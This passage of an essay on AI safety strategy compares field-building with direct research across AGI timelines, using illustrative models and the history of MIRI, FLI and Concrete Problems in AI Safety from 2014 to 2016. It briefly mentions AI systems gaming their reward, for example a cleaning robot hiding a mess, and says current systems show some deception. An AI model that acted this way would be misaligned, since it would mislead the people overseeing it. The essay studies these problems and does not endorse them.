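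- The models weakly suggest that people should focus more on early AGI.
- Better estimates of the ratios could be valuable, because swapping one person's figures for another's might reverse the answer.

The second conclusion matters most for the choice between field-building and direct research. Late AGI will probably receive far more work in future than it has so far, so an extra unit of work is a tiny share of the eventual total but a much larger share of the work to date. That unit achieves little if it only adds to the total, but much more if it makes the whole field grow. Dividing the two median results, 3.3 by 0.66, shows that this gain from growth is five times as large for late AGI as for early AGI.

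The result of 3.3 is too small to overturn Ord's numbers by itself. It compares one hour of research with another, and Cotton-Barratt said that anyone comparing actual projects also has to estimate their leverage. An hour of outreach that produced a hundred hours of research on late AGI would be worth far more than an hour of research on early AGI. If it produced only two or three, the research on early AGI would probably be worth more, depending on how much better targeted the later research was.

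FLI recommended a grant of $119,670 for the better estimates Owen Cotton-Barratt wanted. *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt* (Kumar, 2016) describes his plan to combine existing forecasts of AGI with expert opinion, and to measure nearsightedness by checking how well people in the past had predicted what would help with future problems. After a workshop in June 2016, he decided that the model should also separate cases in which one actor with AI gains a decisive advantage from cases in which nobody does. This would make the model more realistic but add more quantities that nobody knew how to estimate.

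### Were early scenarios neglected?

The median researcher thought late AGI had received three times as much work as early AGI, while the probability ratio made it about four and a half times as likely. Early AGI had therefore received slightly more than its share by likelihood. The estimates suggest it was neglected only when expected future work is included, which brings the ratio of total late to early work to ten to one. In the direct-value model, early work is the better choice until that ratio falls to about three to one.

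It is also unclear which work the researchers were counting. A reader of the online discussion asked whether MIRI's research was work on early AGI. Cotton-Barratt replied that he had not wanted to take a position on which work qualified, and acknowledged that the answer would affect the estimates. Two people could therefore give very different ratios for past work even if they agreed on what work had been done.

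Cotton-Barratt also considered whether people would neglect early AGI for psychological reasons. People like problems to be close and concrete, which might draw them to early scenarios, but they also hate to look silly. Someone who reasonably gives early AGI a 1% chance and spends twenty years preparing for it has a 99% chance of seeming to have wasted those years. He thought the fear of looking silly was probably the stronger effect. He also thought that a large effort that seemed confident of early AGI could damage the wider field's credibility if AGI didn't arrive early, making it harder to get attention for the more likely late case.

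Any such neglect can disappear if people act on the argument. In 2026, Ord still recommended that governments, academics and civil society do more to prepare for early AI, but he suspected that people who already worked on AI risk were betting on it rather than just hedging. Each extra person who works on early AGI makes the next one less valuable, so the 2015 estimate of 3.3 is a poor guide to the right choice a decade later.

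### If returns are not logarithmic

Cotton-Barratt warned that the models relied heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns. He defended this assumption on theoretical grounds for whole research fields. His *Areas of endeavour* describes a field as containing many problems whose difficulties range over several orders of magnitude and whose benefits have little to do with their difficulty. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, each doubling of effort brings roughly the same benefit.

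He then tried some cases in a spreadsheet. In one, a field had 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, and researchers divided their effort equally among those still unsolved. Raising total effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units cut the value of an extra unit by a factor of about 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns imply a factor of 2. With 200 problems the factor was 1.9. He doubted that the gap from logarithmic returns mattered much, because it came from the model running out of problems, and researchers in real fields usually find new ones.

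It would affect the comparison between early and late AGI, though. If each doubling of total work divides the value of extra work by only 1.4, then ten times as much total work makes an extra unit about a third as valuable, and the direct-value result falls from 3.3 to about 1. With a factor of 1.9, the result falls only to 2.8.

A more serious problem is that the approximation can fail near the beginning of a field, which is where AI safety was in 2015. The Global Priorities Project gave the example of a task that has a part of unknown difficulty and a predictable part that takes 1,000 units of work, so it can't be completed with less than 1,000 units. If AI safety is like this, and a dozen people work on it for 20 years before early AGI arrives, they will have done 240 researcher-years of work, and one more will make no difference. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky that safety needs a long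 chain of discoveries should worry that if AGI arrives early, little work will have been done and a little more wouldn't help.

### If growth stops, or comes from elsewhere

The growth model assumes that work on each problem keeps growing exponentially until AGI arrives, and that past work drives this growth. Cotton-Barratt thought both assumptions were probably unrealistic and that they favoured late AGI.

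Suppose that work on late AGI reaches 5,000 researcher-years by 2035, and that an early push has added 1% to that, or 50 researcher-years. If the field then levels off at 1,000 researchers with or without the push, the total by 2065 is about 35,000 researcher-years. The 50 extra are now only about 0.14% of it, so the push is worth a seventh of what the model assumes. For AGI in 2065, the growth model's result would rise from 0.66 to about 4.6 in favour of early work. (The figures are invented, but any long plateau has a similar effect.)

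Growth from outside the field also weakens the case for early recruitment. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from a research group, predicts that governments and philanthropists will put more into preventing AI takeover if they have longer to notice the danger. If they would do so anyway as AI improves, recruiting people early does not multiply their efforts. Their money and staff still add to the total work on late AGI, which makes early AGI relatively more neglected.

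Fast growth strengthens the direct-value case for early AGI in the same way. If early AGI is 10 years away and late AGI is 45 years away, total work would differ about tenfold at a growth rate of 7% a year. At 14% a year, the lower of the two rates that would turn Ord's one hour into a hundred, it would differ nearly a hundredfold.

The same note from Forethought distinguishes people who can do useful research immediately from people who have money to give, which the 2015 models do not. It argues that the researchers probably have most influence if AI research is fully automated by about 2027, because new projects and new staff would take too long to prepare. Funders may do more good if it happens around 2035, since they would have time to spend large sums well. An experienced researcher and a donor could therefore agree on every probability in 2026 and still be right to prepare for different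 dates.

### If early and late research help each other

In the growth model, each problem has its own total, and work on one does not help solve the other. Cotton-Barratt called this assumption unrealistic but was not sure which way it biased the answer.

The direction depends on whether early work helps late work more than late work helps early work. If a fraction s of each unit of early work also counts as work on late AGI, and no late work counts toward early AGI, the growth model's result becomes 0.66 + s, which favors early work when s is above 0.34. If the same fraction carries over in both directions, the result moves closer to 1 but never exceeds it.

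There is some reason to expect work aimed at early AGI to help with late AGI more than the reverse. A paper written in 2016 will still be available in 2046, but a student who begins training for late AGI may not be ready in time for early AGI. A reader of *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time* suggested that FLI's grants for early AGI could create a research environment that would later produce more and better work on late AGI. Forethought similarly points out that researchers can move to other problems if AGI takes longer than they expected.

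The research may not last as well as the community. Kumar gives the example of people who spend years making deep neural networks safe and transparent, only for AGI to use an entirely different design. Their papers would then be of little use, although their experience might still help. Cotton-Barratt (2017) later recommended a portfolio of work across several AI scenarios, which makes sense if returns diminish within each scenario and nobody knows how much work on one would help in another.

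The growth model also assumes no delay, so an hour of outreach raises the total immediately. The 20-year cutoff between early and late AI obscures how much this matters, because AGI in 2018 and AGI in 2034 both count as early, though a student recruited in 2015 would be too late only for the first.

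## How far away AI must be for field growth to pay more

Outreach produces less research than a year of direct work if AGI comes soon, and more if it comes late. It breaks even once the recruits have done as much research as the recruiter gave up, which happens long before they reach Ord's hundred hours. People who say that growth is worthwhile only on long timelines are assuming that the break-even date is far away. Ord's figure makes this look plausible because compounding alone would take decades to produce a hundred hours.

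### The break-even date

The following calculation is an illustration with invented inputs. Suppose someone has one working year to spend. If she spends it on research, she produces one unit. If she spends it on outreach, she produces nothing during the payoff lag of L years, after which the field has *a* extra researchers who would not otherwise have joined. They recruit others, so the research that the whole group does each year grows at a rate g. By year T, the outreach has produced

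R(T) = (a/g) × (exp(g(T − L)) − 1)

units of research. Setting this equal to 1 gives exp(g(T − L)) = 1 + g/a, so the break-even date is

T* = L + (1/g) × ln(1 + g/a)

With a lag of 4 years, a tenth of a recruit per year of outreach and growth of 20%, the break-even date T* is 4 + ln(3)/0.2, or about 9.5 years. If the recruits never recruit anyone, the tenth of a researcher takes ten years to produce one unit of research, so the break-even date is L + 1/a, or 14 years. Outreach therefore overtakes research even without compounding, but about four and a half years later.

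| Inputs | Break-even with compounding | Break-even without compounding |
|---|---|---|
| L = 4, a = 0.1, g = 20% | 9.5 years | 14 years |
| L = 1 | 6.5 | 11 |
| L = 8 | 13.5 | 18 |
| a = 0.02 | 16.0 | 54 |
| a = 0.4 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| g = 10% | 10.9 | 14 |
| g = 30% | 8.6 | 14 |

Each extra year of lag delays the break-even date by a year. The recruitment rate matters most. The growth rate matters less, because outreach breaks even before growth has had long to compound. If a year of outreach produces 0.4 recruits, compounding shortens the time to break even by only six months, but if it produces 0.02, compounding shortens it from 54 years to 16. So the claim that field growth needs long timelines is most accurate when people are hard to recruit.

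The formula also works for negative growth. If the recruits bring in nobody and 5% of them leave each year, the break-even point moves to about 18 years. If 10% leave each year, their total output approaches one unit but never reaches it.

How much a plateau like the one Ord expected reduces the value of outreach depends on its cause. If the recruits stop recruiting three years after they start but continue to do research, the break-even date moves only from 9.5 to 10.2 years. If the field instead runs out of jobs in year 8, each recruit from then on holds a post that someone equally good would have filled. The outreach has produced about 0.6 units by then and adds nothing afterward, even if AGI is a century away.

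### When the date is uncertain

Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so suppose it will take T years, where T is either 5 or 25. The field has 50 people and grows at 20% a year, and the other inputs stay the same. By year T, the field will have done 50 × (exp(0.2T) − 1)/0.2 researcher-years of new work.

| | AGI in 5 years | AGI in 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Work by the rest of the field | 430 | 36,900 |
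| Extra work from a year of research | 1 | 1 |
| Extra work from a year of outreach | 0.11 | 32.8 |
| Research as a share of the field's work | 0.233% | 0.003% |
| Outreach as a share of the field's work | 0.026% | 0.089% |

If returns are linear, every unit of work is equally valuable. Let p be the probability that AGI arrives in 5 years. Outreach then produces 0.11p + 32.8(1 − p) units on average, compared with one unit from direct research. The two are equal when p = 31.8/32.7, so direct research produces more on average only if the probability of AGI in 5 years is above about 97%.

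Under logarithmic returns, the value of extra work depends on its share of the total. Research beats outreach by 0.207 percentage points (0.233 − 0.026) in the early case and trails it by 0.086 points in the late case. If p is the probability of the early case, research has the higher expected value when 0.207p is greater than 0.086(1 − p), or when p is above about 29%.

The thresholds differ so much because a year of research is a much larger share of the total if AGI comes early. In the late case, outreach adds 33 units to 36,900 others. The recruits' group grows at the same rate as everyone else, so its share levels off at about 0.09%, as in Cotton-Barratt's growth model, where the AGI date cancels out. Moving the late date from 25 to 50 years raises the threshold only to 30% under logarithmic returns, but to 99.98% under linear returns, where every additional unit still counts in full.

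Changing the size of the field from 50 to 500 would not move either threshold, since it divides the value of both options by ten. Under logarithmic returns, 250 researcher-years of past work would raise the threshold to about 40%, because another year of research would be a smaller share of the early total. Lengthening the lag to 8 years would lower the thresholds to 93% and 14%, because outreach would then achieve nothing in the early case.

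In 2014, anyone who trusted Müller and Bostrom's survey would have given AGI less than a 10% chance of arriving within five years, and would have chosen outreach whether returns were linear or logarithmic. The choice is harder in 2026 for someone who relies on the Metaculus date of October 2032. They give AGI a roughly even chance of arriving within six years, which favours outreach if returns are linear and direct research if they are logarithmic. Linear returns seem unlikely over such a range, but a curve between the two could reverse the choice even if the date stayed the same.

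### How long recruits take

Cotton-Barratt allowed for a lag of decades, but later evidence suggests the lag is several years for most students and much shorter for people who already have the skills.

The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours wrote in the notes to its December 2018 review that people typically read its material for several years before being convinced to change direction. The lags in its examples varied widely. Habiba Islam attended the charity's first presentation in 2011, then trained as a barrister and worked as a consultant, and took a job supporting FHI and another Oxford institute in 2018. Zac Kenton was planning an academic career in theoretical physics in 2016, and by the time of the review he was a postdoctoral researcher in machine learning, based at FHI. He was already a PhD student with a mathematics degree when he changed direction, so he had much less left to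 learn than a school-leaver. The charity selected both as successes, and neither example shows a typical lag.

MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers, has somewhat broader data from a 2024 survey of alumni of its first four cohorts, the earliest of which began in the winter of 2021–22. Of the 72 who replied, 78% were working on alignment and 68% had published alignment research during or since the programme. This suggests a lag of less than three years between entering the programme and publishing, although the most common publication was a post on the forum LessWrong. Most had also done much of their training elsewhere, since 40% had a master's degree and another 20% a doctorate.

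The replies came from 46% of the alumni, and people who had left the field may have been less likely to answer. If none of the alumni who didn't reply were working on alignment, the share who were would fall from 78% to about 36%. That share also includes people who would have entered the field without help. Most respondents said their publications possibly or probably would not have happened without MATS, but they were estimating what would have happened otherwise.

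The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that runs research and training programmes, commissioned a model that compares several kinds of field-building with paying a researcher directly. The model's unit is the quality-adjusted research year, which is a year of present-day work by an average machine-learning scientist at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant as making models resist inputs designed to fool them. For undergraduates, the Center assumes about eight years between the start of their third year and the end of a PhD.

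| Programme | Cost | Estimated research years | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, a ten-day programme for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| One talented scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

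The estimate of 84 units a year for the scientist comes from assuming that she is ten times as able as the average and works on a topic ten times as relevant. Even so, the stipends produce twice as much value per dollar as she does, and the workshop about twenty times as much. Attending a workshop can lead a trained researcher to change topic within months, so this kind of field-building could be worthwhile even if AGI is only a few years away.

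The figures are very rough, however. The Center for AI Safety says that most of the inputs to its student model came second-hand after brief thought, and it ran some of the programmes itself. A $5,200 social event scores 29,000 research years per million dollars, which is hard to believe. Atlas also had aims besides AI safety, which the model ignores. Comparing the student programmes is still useful because it shows how much delay reduces the estimated benefit. Low early productivity, people leaving the field and the lower value given to later research together cut it by a factor of about 70 for Atlas and about 20 for the student group, which includes PhD students.

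### How many people one recruiter adds

Universities offer a rough benchmark for *a*. In *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States*, Roy, Velasco and Edwards (2024) divided the number of new engineering PhDs by the number of professors from 2006 to 2021. Over an assumed 20-year career, the average professor produced 8.1 graduates, or about 0.4 a year. Many of these students would have done similar research under someone else. If one in four would not have done so, *a* is 0.1.

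Academic recruitment hardly compounds, though. Roy and colleagues estimate that about one graduate in eight obtains a tenure-track post if the number of posts stays constant. Each professor then produces one successor in a career, so the number of people who can train others does not grow. A young field can avoid this limit while new jobs keep appearing, but if outside funders create those jobs at a steady pace, its growth does not compound as the formula requires. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* found that staff numbers outside technical AI safety grew roughly linearly from 2010 to 2025, although growth sped up around 2023.

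Fellowships may achieve a higher rate. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. If each mentor gives one day a week for three months, a cohort uses about five years of experienced researchers' time. Suppose one fellow in ten becomes a safety researcher who would otherwise have done something else, and a mentor's year is worth ten of a new recruit's. The programme then adds 12 researchers at a cost equal to 50 of their working years, so *a* is 0.24 and the break-even date is about 7 years. (Both assumptions are guesses, and the calculation ignores the staff who run the programme.)

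### Mentors and the quality of recruits

The formula assumes that anyone who wants to join can be useful after L years, but someone has to train them. In 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, MATS found that a shortage of senior researchers was a major bottleneck for technical organisations. Each senior researcher could mentor only a few juniors before supervision got worse, and organisations with money to hire still turned promising people away.

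Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS, gives figures for this bottleneck in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025). Applications from prospective fellows were growing by 80% a year and applications from mentors by 120%, but the number of employed researchers by only 25%. Kidd uses the gap to argue for more founders and training programmes. It also implies that outreach to students has a much lower *a* than it did when few people had heard of the field. A discussion of the essay gives MATS's acceptance rate as 33% in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. At the 2025 rate, one more applicant will usually be rejected or displace someone else, so a person who can mentor, or start an organisation that employs mentors, adds more.

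The organisations MATS interviewed also expected to need fewer junior staff for technical execution within two to five years, as AI took over more of that work. A recruit with a four-year lag might arrive just as demand for the work falls. The formula gives a year of a recruit's research the same value whenever it comes, so it overstates the benefit of recruiting people who will not develop the judgement to direct research.

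Kidd says he doesn't really understand Ord's worry about dilution, since later programmes and grantmakers can keep their standards high even if outreach attracts many weak candidates. This is a fair reply about people who never get a grant or a job, but assessing candidates takes up the time of the same scarce senior people. One commenter on the essay thought it obvious that the median MATS participant had become worse over several cohorts, and said that many could not explain why AI might be an existential risk. MATS replied that mentor ratings, job placements and scores on a coding test had all improved. Both may be right, since a better engineer can have a weaker grasp of the problem. If quality falls by 10% a year while numbers grow by 20%, the effective growth rate is about 10% and the break-even date moves to 10.9 years.

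The formula also ignores how much research must be done in sequence. A comment reproduced in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies* warns that a calculation with no term for serial research will always seem to favor more growth. This formula treats 33 recruits working for one year as equal to one person working for 33 years, which is wrong if safety research is as serial as Yudkowsky thought.

### Research that recruits, and recruits who build AI

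Direct research also attracts people to the field, which changes the break-even date more than anything else. The Center for AI Safety values research done next year 20% less than research done today, partly because early work helps a field grow. It suggests that if mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, had begun a year earlier, it might now have 20% more researchers. At this discount rate, a year of research done today is worth about six years of research done eight years from now.

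Applying the same discount to the recruits in the original example moves the break-even date from 9.5 years away to about 40. With a 15% discount it is about 18 years away, and with a 30% discount, which the Center for AI Safety also considers plausible, outreach never breaks even. The recruits' work still grows by 20% a year, but it loses value about as fast. The case for growing first therefore depends on outreach bringing in more people than good research would, which is less obvious than the claim that growth compounds.

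Some people instead give later research more weight. If better models and concepts make research 20% more valuable each year, as someone who takes Ord's nearsightedness seriously might believe, the break-even point falls to 6.7 years. The Center for AI Safety replies that AGI will probably use deep learning and that current systems already show some forms of deception, so present research should still apply to AGI. This argument was much stronger after large language models appeared than it would have been in 2014.

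Recruits can also do harm if they go on to speed up AI development. A commenter on Kidd's essay helped MIRI recruit at its AIRCS workshops (AI Risk for Computer Scientists) from 2018 to 2020. The participant he most clearly influenced began with little interest in AI safety and decided to work on it. A few months later, that person left a job outside machine learning to build more capable AI at OpenAI. The commenter still guessed that the workshops did more good than harm.

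Few MATS alumni seem to work on AI capabilities. Only one of the 72 respondents reported doing so, or three of 74 if two late replies count. If 4% of recruits speed up AI and each cancels the work of five safety researchers, *a* falls from 0.1 to 0.076 and the break-even date moves to 10.4 years away. At that rate, outreach becomes worthless only if each cancels the work of 24 safety researchers. That may be possible for an unusually talented engineer at a leading company, and the share of recruits who speed up AI could be higher at events for people who have not already chosen safety. Those recruits also bring AGI closer, which leaves the others less time to reach the break-even date.

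## Workshops, conferences and grants, 2014 to 2016

In the summer of 2015, MIRI's three researchers ran six workshops and helped to put on a three-week training programme, giving up some of their research time to find other researchers. MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) attributes the push to rising interest in AI safety, which the institute noticed in 2014 and which grew further after Bostrom's book and a conference in Puerto Rico. MIRI did not cite the expected distance of AGI as a reason, although Ord and Cotton-Barratt had been modelling this kind of trade-off and the surveyed experts' median date for AGI was still 25 years away. How fast MIRI then expanded depended on money. It published several possible plans and chose between them based on the $632,011 raised by its summer fundraiser.

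### The Puerto Rico conference

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held its first conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. Participants included people who build AI at universities and companies, and specialists in economics, law and ethics. FLI's *AI conference* (2015) describes the goal as finding research directions that would help maximise the future benefits of AI while avoiding pitfalls. FLI kept the media out and asked participants not to share others' remarks without their permission, so that people would speak frankly. The stated goal includes no date for AGI, and because of the confidentiality rule we mostly don't know what participants told each other about timelines.

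The guests included Stuart Russell, the presidents of two large AI societies, Elon Musk, and staff from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, as well as people from FHI, CSER and MIRI. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, arrived expecting to argue with people who denied that superintelligent machines were a serious risk. He found quick agreement that there was a lot of work to do. MIRI called the conference the turning point of the year, though it also traced some of the momentum to earlier summits, blogs and research that its donors had paid for. (It was about to ask those donors for more.)

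The conference led to an open letter, signed by many AI researchers, and a document on research priorities. Musk then gave FLI $10 million for research, the largest gift the field had yet received. He said he gave it because leading AI researchers were saying that safety was important, and he agreed with them. His statement included no forecast of when AGI would arrive.

The conference also led quickly to funded research. Musk had announced the gift by 15 January, FLI chose the grant winners by July, and most of the projects were due to start by September, about eight months after the conference. The people in San Juan already had laboratories, students and research skills, so persuading them would have been worthwhile even if AGI had been only ten years away.

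### FLI's grants

Nearly 300 applicants answered FLI's call for proposals. On 1 July 2015, Tegmark announced in *And the winners are…* that 37 teams would receive about $7 million over three years. Of this, $6 million came from Musk's gift and $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy. That is about $2.4 million a year, more than AI Impacts' estimate of $1.75 million for the whole field in 2014, although some of the grants covered subjects such as the economic effects of AI and human control of weapons.

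Very little of the money went to training people. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists $88,050 for SPARC, the summer camp that MIRI also sponsored, and $111,757 for work with AI researchers by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. Together these awards are about 3% of the total. Bostrom's new centre for AI strategy received $1.5 million, and most of the rest paid for research projects.

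Even so, Open Philanthropy justified its contribution largely as field-building. Its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes the programme as the first set of grants explicitly meant to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety. Open Philanthropy wanted strong proposals to succeed and applicants to feel that applying had been worth their time, since talented people who were turned down might lose interest in the subject. It thought some of the projects would have found money elsewhere. That would normally count heavily against a grant, but Open Philanthropy was not very worried because it also valued the effects on the research community.

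Open Philanthropy's only claim about timing was that AI might plausibly match human performance at a wide range of cognitive tasks "sometime this century". This is a reason to care about AI risk, but it covers both 2025 and 2095, so a funder can't use it to decide whether to recruit or do research first. Open Philanthropy relied more on the field being young. It thought nobody could yet be confident about which research directions would matter, so it wanted people from many backgrounds to try different ones. Ord had started from the same uncertainty but concluded that most specific research should wait.

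One winner, Cotton-Barratt, did discuss timing. He wrote in the summary of his FLI project that people would probably not have to deal with superintelligent AI "for many years". He thought this might favour building the field's long-term capabilities, but repeated his point that work on near-term problems has to happen soon if it is to happen at all. FLI was therefore funding research on the timing question while distributing the rest of the money without an answer to it.

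The programme had a weakness as a way of recruiting researchers. Deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners, and mainstream machine-learning researchers were the people AI safety most lacked. FLI capped overheads at 15% and, on reviewers' advice, told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Open Philanthropy suspected that the modest budgets and long applications had put some people off, and some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy did not expect to be able to judge the projects' success with confidence, because their full benefits lay in the long-term development of the field. It was also not a detached judge, since its staff had many personal ties to applicants and two staff members shared a house with Soares.

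### MIRI's workshops and summer fellows

MIRI began preparing to grow soon after the Puerto Rico conference, because it expected the event to bring in more interested people. It wanted to ease what it called its "talent bottleneck" by finding more people who could do its kind of research. Alongside the workshops, it created the MIRI Summer Fellows Program with CFAR to give computer scientists and mathematicians three weeks of training. Invited participants paid nothing, and some also received help with travel.

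The organisers planned the fellows programme at short notice and confirmed it only after finding enough good applicants. They thought they could not have planned it a year earlier, because AI risk had since become much more acceptable as a subject and mathematicians who would have been hard to interest before were now applying. Their argument was about opportunity and would have applied equally well if they had expected AGI in 2025. MIRI's July 2015 account of the programmes gives no AGI date of its own. Its closest statement to one is a quotation from Bill Gates, who expected machine intelligence to become strong enough to be a concern a few decades after machines started doing many human jobs.

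MIRI took on many smaller field-building projects in the same year. It ran six research retreats and sponsored 36 MIRIx events, local meetings that other people organised to work on its research problems. It also helped run a decision theory conference at Cambridge and a ten-week seminar at Berkeley.

The research team grew from three to six in 2015, but only part of that growth came from the summer programmes. Patrick LaVictoire joined in March, before they began. In July, MIRI cited two researchers due to start in late summer as a sign that its recruiting was working, but in its later review of the year it listed only two job offers that resulted directly from the workshops and the fellows programme. These went to Scott Garrabrant, who joined in December, and Mihály Bárász, who planned to join later.

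That may still have been worthwhile. MIRI's review gives no separate cost for the workshops, but if they and the fellows programme took three months from each of MIRI's three researchers, nine months of research were lost. Garrabrant had made up for that by September 2016 if he was as productive as they were and would not otherwise have joined. He might have joined anyway, and the calculation leaves out CFAR's time and all the money. But even if including these tripled the total to the equivalent of 27 months of research, Garrabrant alone would have made up for it in a little over two years, since he already had the mathematics he needed.

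Garrabrant's main result came quickly too. By autumn 2016 he had developed logical induction, a framework for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or disproved them. In a public Q&A that October (MIRI 2016), Soares recalled saying a year earlier that he would be thrilled by serious progress on any one of five open problems within five years. He thought logical induction was serious progress on two of them, and perhaps three. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought it was important, but Open Philanthropy's reviewers had been unimpressed by earlier results that led to it. Soares said it was one step towards understanding good reasoning and could not be used directly to align an AI system.

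### The 2016 colloquium

MIRI had hoped to bring in a few professors for the summer of 2016 and pay their salaries while they worked with its staff. Its research advisers helped turn this plan into a larger and looser event, the Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI, which MIRI hosted with FHI. MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) reports that more than 50 people from 25 institutions attended over 22 days, with about 15 present on a typical day. The series included 17 talks and four weekend workshops on making AI systems transparent, making them tolerate errors, specifying what people want from them, and modelling how several agents interact.

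The aim was to let AI scientists who already cared about safety share recent work, so this was field-building among people who needed little or no training. One talk described an FLI-funded project at Oregon State University on AI systems that recognise situations their designers did not anticipate. Some participants built test environments for OpenAI's reinforcement-learning toolkit, for example to study whether a learning system will let people interrupt it. MIRI reported new collaborations, although it was too early to know what they would produce. Participants said the event needed more structure, and MIRI decided to make future events shorter and more focused.

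MIRI and CFAR ran the fellows programme again that June, for 16 days. The 14 participants ranged from undergraduates to assistant professors and start-up founders. The programme began with a four-day CFAR retreat, followed by two days on MIRI's research agenda and three days of joint research. The last three days covered forecasting practice, conversations with MIRI's researchers and plans for later work. By then MIRI had gained one full-time and two part-time researchers from the 2015 programme, but it said hiring was secondary to teaching problem-solving skills and mathematical intuition.

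MIRI's recap gives no cost or expected AGI date for either of the 2016 programmes. That autumn, MIRI thought smarter-than-human AI might be 15 years away or 150. An organisation that uncertain could reasonably spend the summer either running a summer school or doing research.

### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

In June 2016, six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI and Stanford published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They separated accidents from deliberate misuse and described five ways a machine-learning system might cause an accident. A cleaning robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room, or earn its reward by hiding the mess. It might try something dangerous while learning, or behave badly in a building unlike the one where it trained. Its owner might also be unable to check its work often enough.

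Working out which failures were distinct and how to study them with existing methods was research, though the paper did not solve them. The paper also made it easier for machine-learning researchers to take part, because it stated the problems in terms they already used and suggested work they could begin immediately. A graduate student could study side effects without an opinion on superintelligence or when AGI would arrive. That gave the paper a much larger potential audience than MIRI's agenda, which required an interest in mathematical logic and usually some sympathy for MIRI's view of the risk.

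The paper's authorship probably mattered as well. Soares said several AI researchers, some quite prominent, had told him they had agreed with the concerns about safety for some time but had only recently felt comfortable saying so. He thought the paper was "perhaps marking the inflection point" in this change, and that FLI's conference had also helped. Their effects are hard to separate. Both can show researchers that their colleagues are worried, but a research agenda like the paper's also gives them problems to work on, and Open Philanthropy said it was interested in funding that work.

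When a field is this easy to enter, people who join to make cleaning robots more reliable may never turn to the problems that appear only in much more capable systems. MIRI had expressed the same fear in 2015 about drones and driverless cars. It still welcomed the paper because the paper's agenda overlapped enough with its own. Both included reward tampering, for example.

### What MIRI made of the mainstream

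In its August 2016 strategy update, MIRI listed *Concrete Problems* among several signs that AI alignment was going "(relatively) mainstream". It also pointed to work by Russell and his students on how AI systems might learn human values, and to a collaboration between DeepMind and FHI on corrigibility, the problem of building an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off. The press and Google's Eric Schmidt had reacted well to that collaboration.

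MIRI still put its own technical research first, then expanding its team, then building ties with other researchers. It argued that its approach would remain unusual even in a larger field, because it concentrated on the long-term, poorly understood problems that universities and companies had least incentive to study. It wanted more workshops for academics, and especially research that would also draw other people in. It was about to devote half its research effort to a new agenda, led by Jessica Taylor, on aligning systems similar to current machine learning, partly because the agenda might encourage machine-learning researchers to do more alignment work.

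The August update gives no AGI date, but in the October discussion a member of staff explained that the new agenda's designers had imagined that the technology for AGI would exist in about 20 years and would resemble deep learning, and had asked what research they would do in that case. Another reason, which Cotton-Barratt had also given in 2015, was that early scenarios are more neglected. An expected date therefore affected which problems MIRI chose to study in 2016, but its accounts of the workshops and summer programmes don't show a similar effect on the decision to run them.

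The October answers also explain why MIRI was giving a smaller share of its time to outreach. Interest in AI risk had risen sharply over two years, which made outreach to academics more useful. The main reason for the shift was that researchers at OpenAI, Google, Berkeley and Oxford were now often better placed than MIRI to talk to sceptics and newcomers. In 2014 and 2015, MIRI had not known whether anyone else would take on this work. Once others did, MIRI could leave more of it to them. By a rough estimate, it was spending six hours on research for every hour of outreach. The total amount of outreach was probably still rising, but its share fell as the research team grew.

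OpenAI, which started in late 2015, affected MIRI's plans in two ways. Its staff could spread the basic case for AI safety, so MIRI needed to do less of this outreach, and that would have been true even if OpenAI had no influence on when AGI arrived. OpenAI's spending also probably brought AGI closer, so MIRI gave slightly more attention to research that would help if AGI came soon.

### Cotton-Barratt's donation

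In *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year*, dated 30 November 2016, Cotton-Barratt described a similar change from a donor's perspective. Two or three years earlier, he had wanted AI safety to engage with mainstream AI and become an academic field that attracted many researchers. MIRI's abstract work was far from ideal for that purpose. He had thought this work might eventually be important but was "less time-critical than field-building".

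By late 2016, he noted, other people were building the field quite quickly, as shown by *Concrete Problems*, FLI's grants, the new safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, and a Berkeley research centre that Open Philanthropy was funding. He expected the trend to continue for at least another year or two. That would make MIRI's research a much smaller share of all safety work than before, so adding to it looked more valuable. He was not convinced that MIRI's agenda, or any other, was what AI safety needed, and he wanted the field to pursue several.

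He gave three reasons for changing his mind: his opinion of MIRI's approach had improved slightly, MIRI was explaining its work better, and the distribution of work across the field had shifted significantly. His reasons did not include a new estimate of when AGI would arrive, and he still wrote about AI becoming more powerful "over the coming decades".

Cotton-Barratt assessed donations separately from labour, however. He thought that the mainstream projects had enough funding but too few people, so another donation would not add much. MIRI had developed a way of finding researchers and had just missed its fundraising target. Bensinger, in *MIRI December 2016 Newsletter* (2016), gave the shortfall as $160,000 and recommended the essay to potential donors. Cotton-Barratt guessed, though he was very unsure, that this difference made MIRI between 5 and 20 times more attractive as a use of money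 than as a use of someone's labour. A machine-learning researcher who agreed with the essay might reasonably have joined DeepMind and donated to MIRI.

He acknowledged that if the mainstream field was short of people, 80,000 Hours or CFAR might use the money better by recruiting and training people for the whole field. He leaned towards MIRI because he thought the field also lacked solid research agendas, and that MIRI might be well placed to develop one. He wanted every agenda to put building a foundation that could attract future talent ahead of quick technical results. His case for funding research was therefore partly a case for later field-building.

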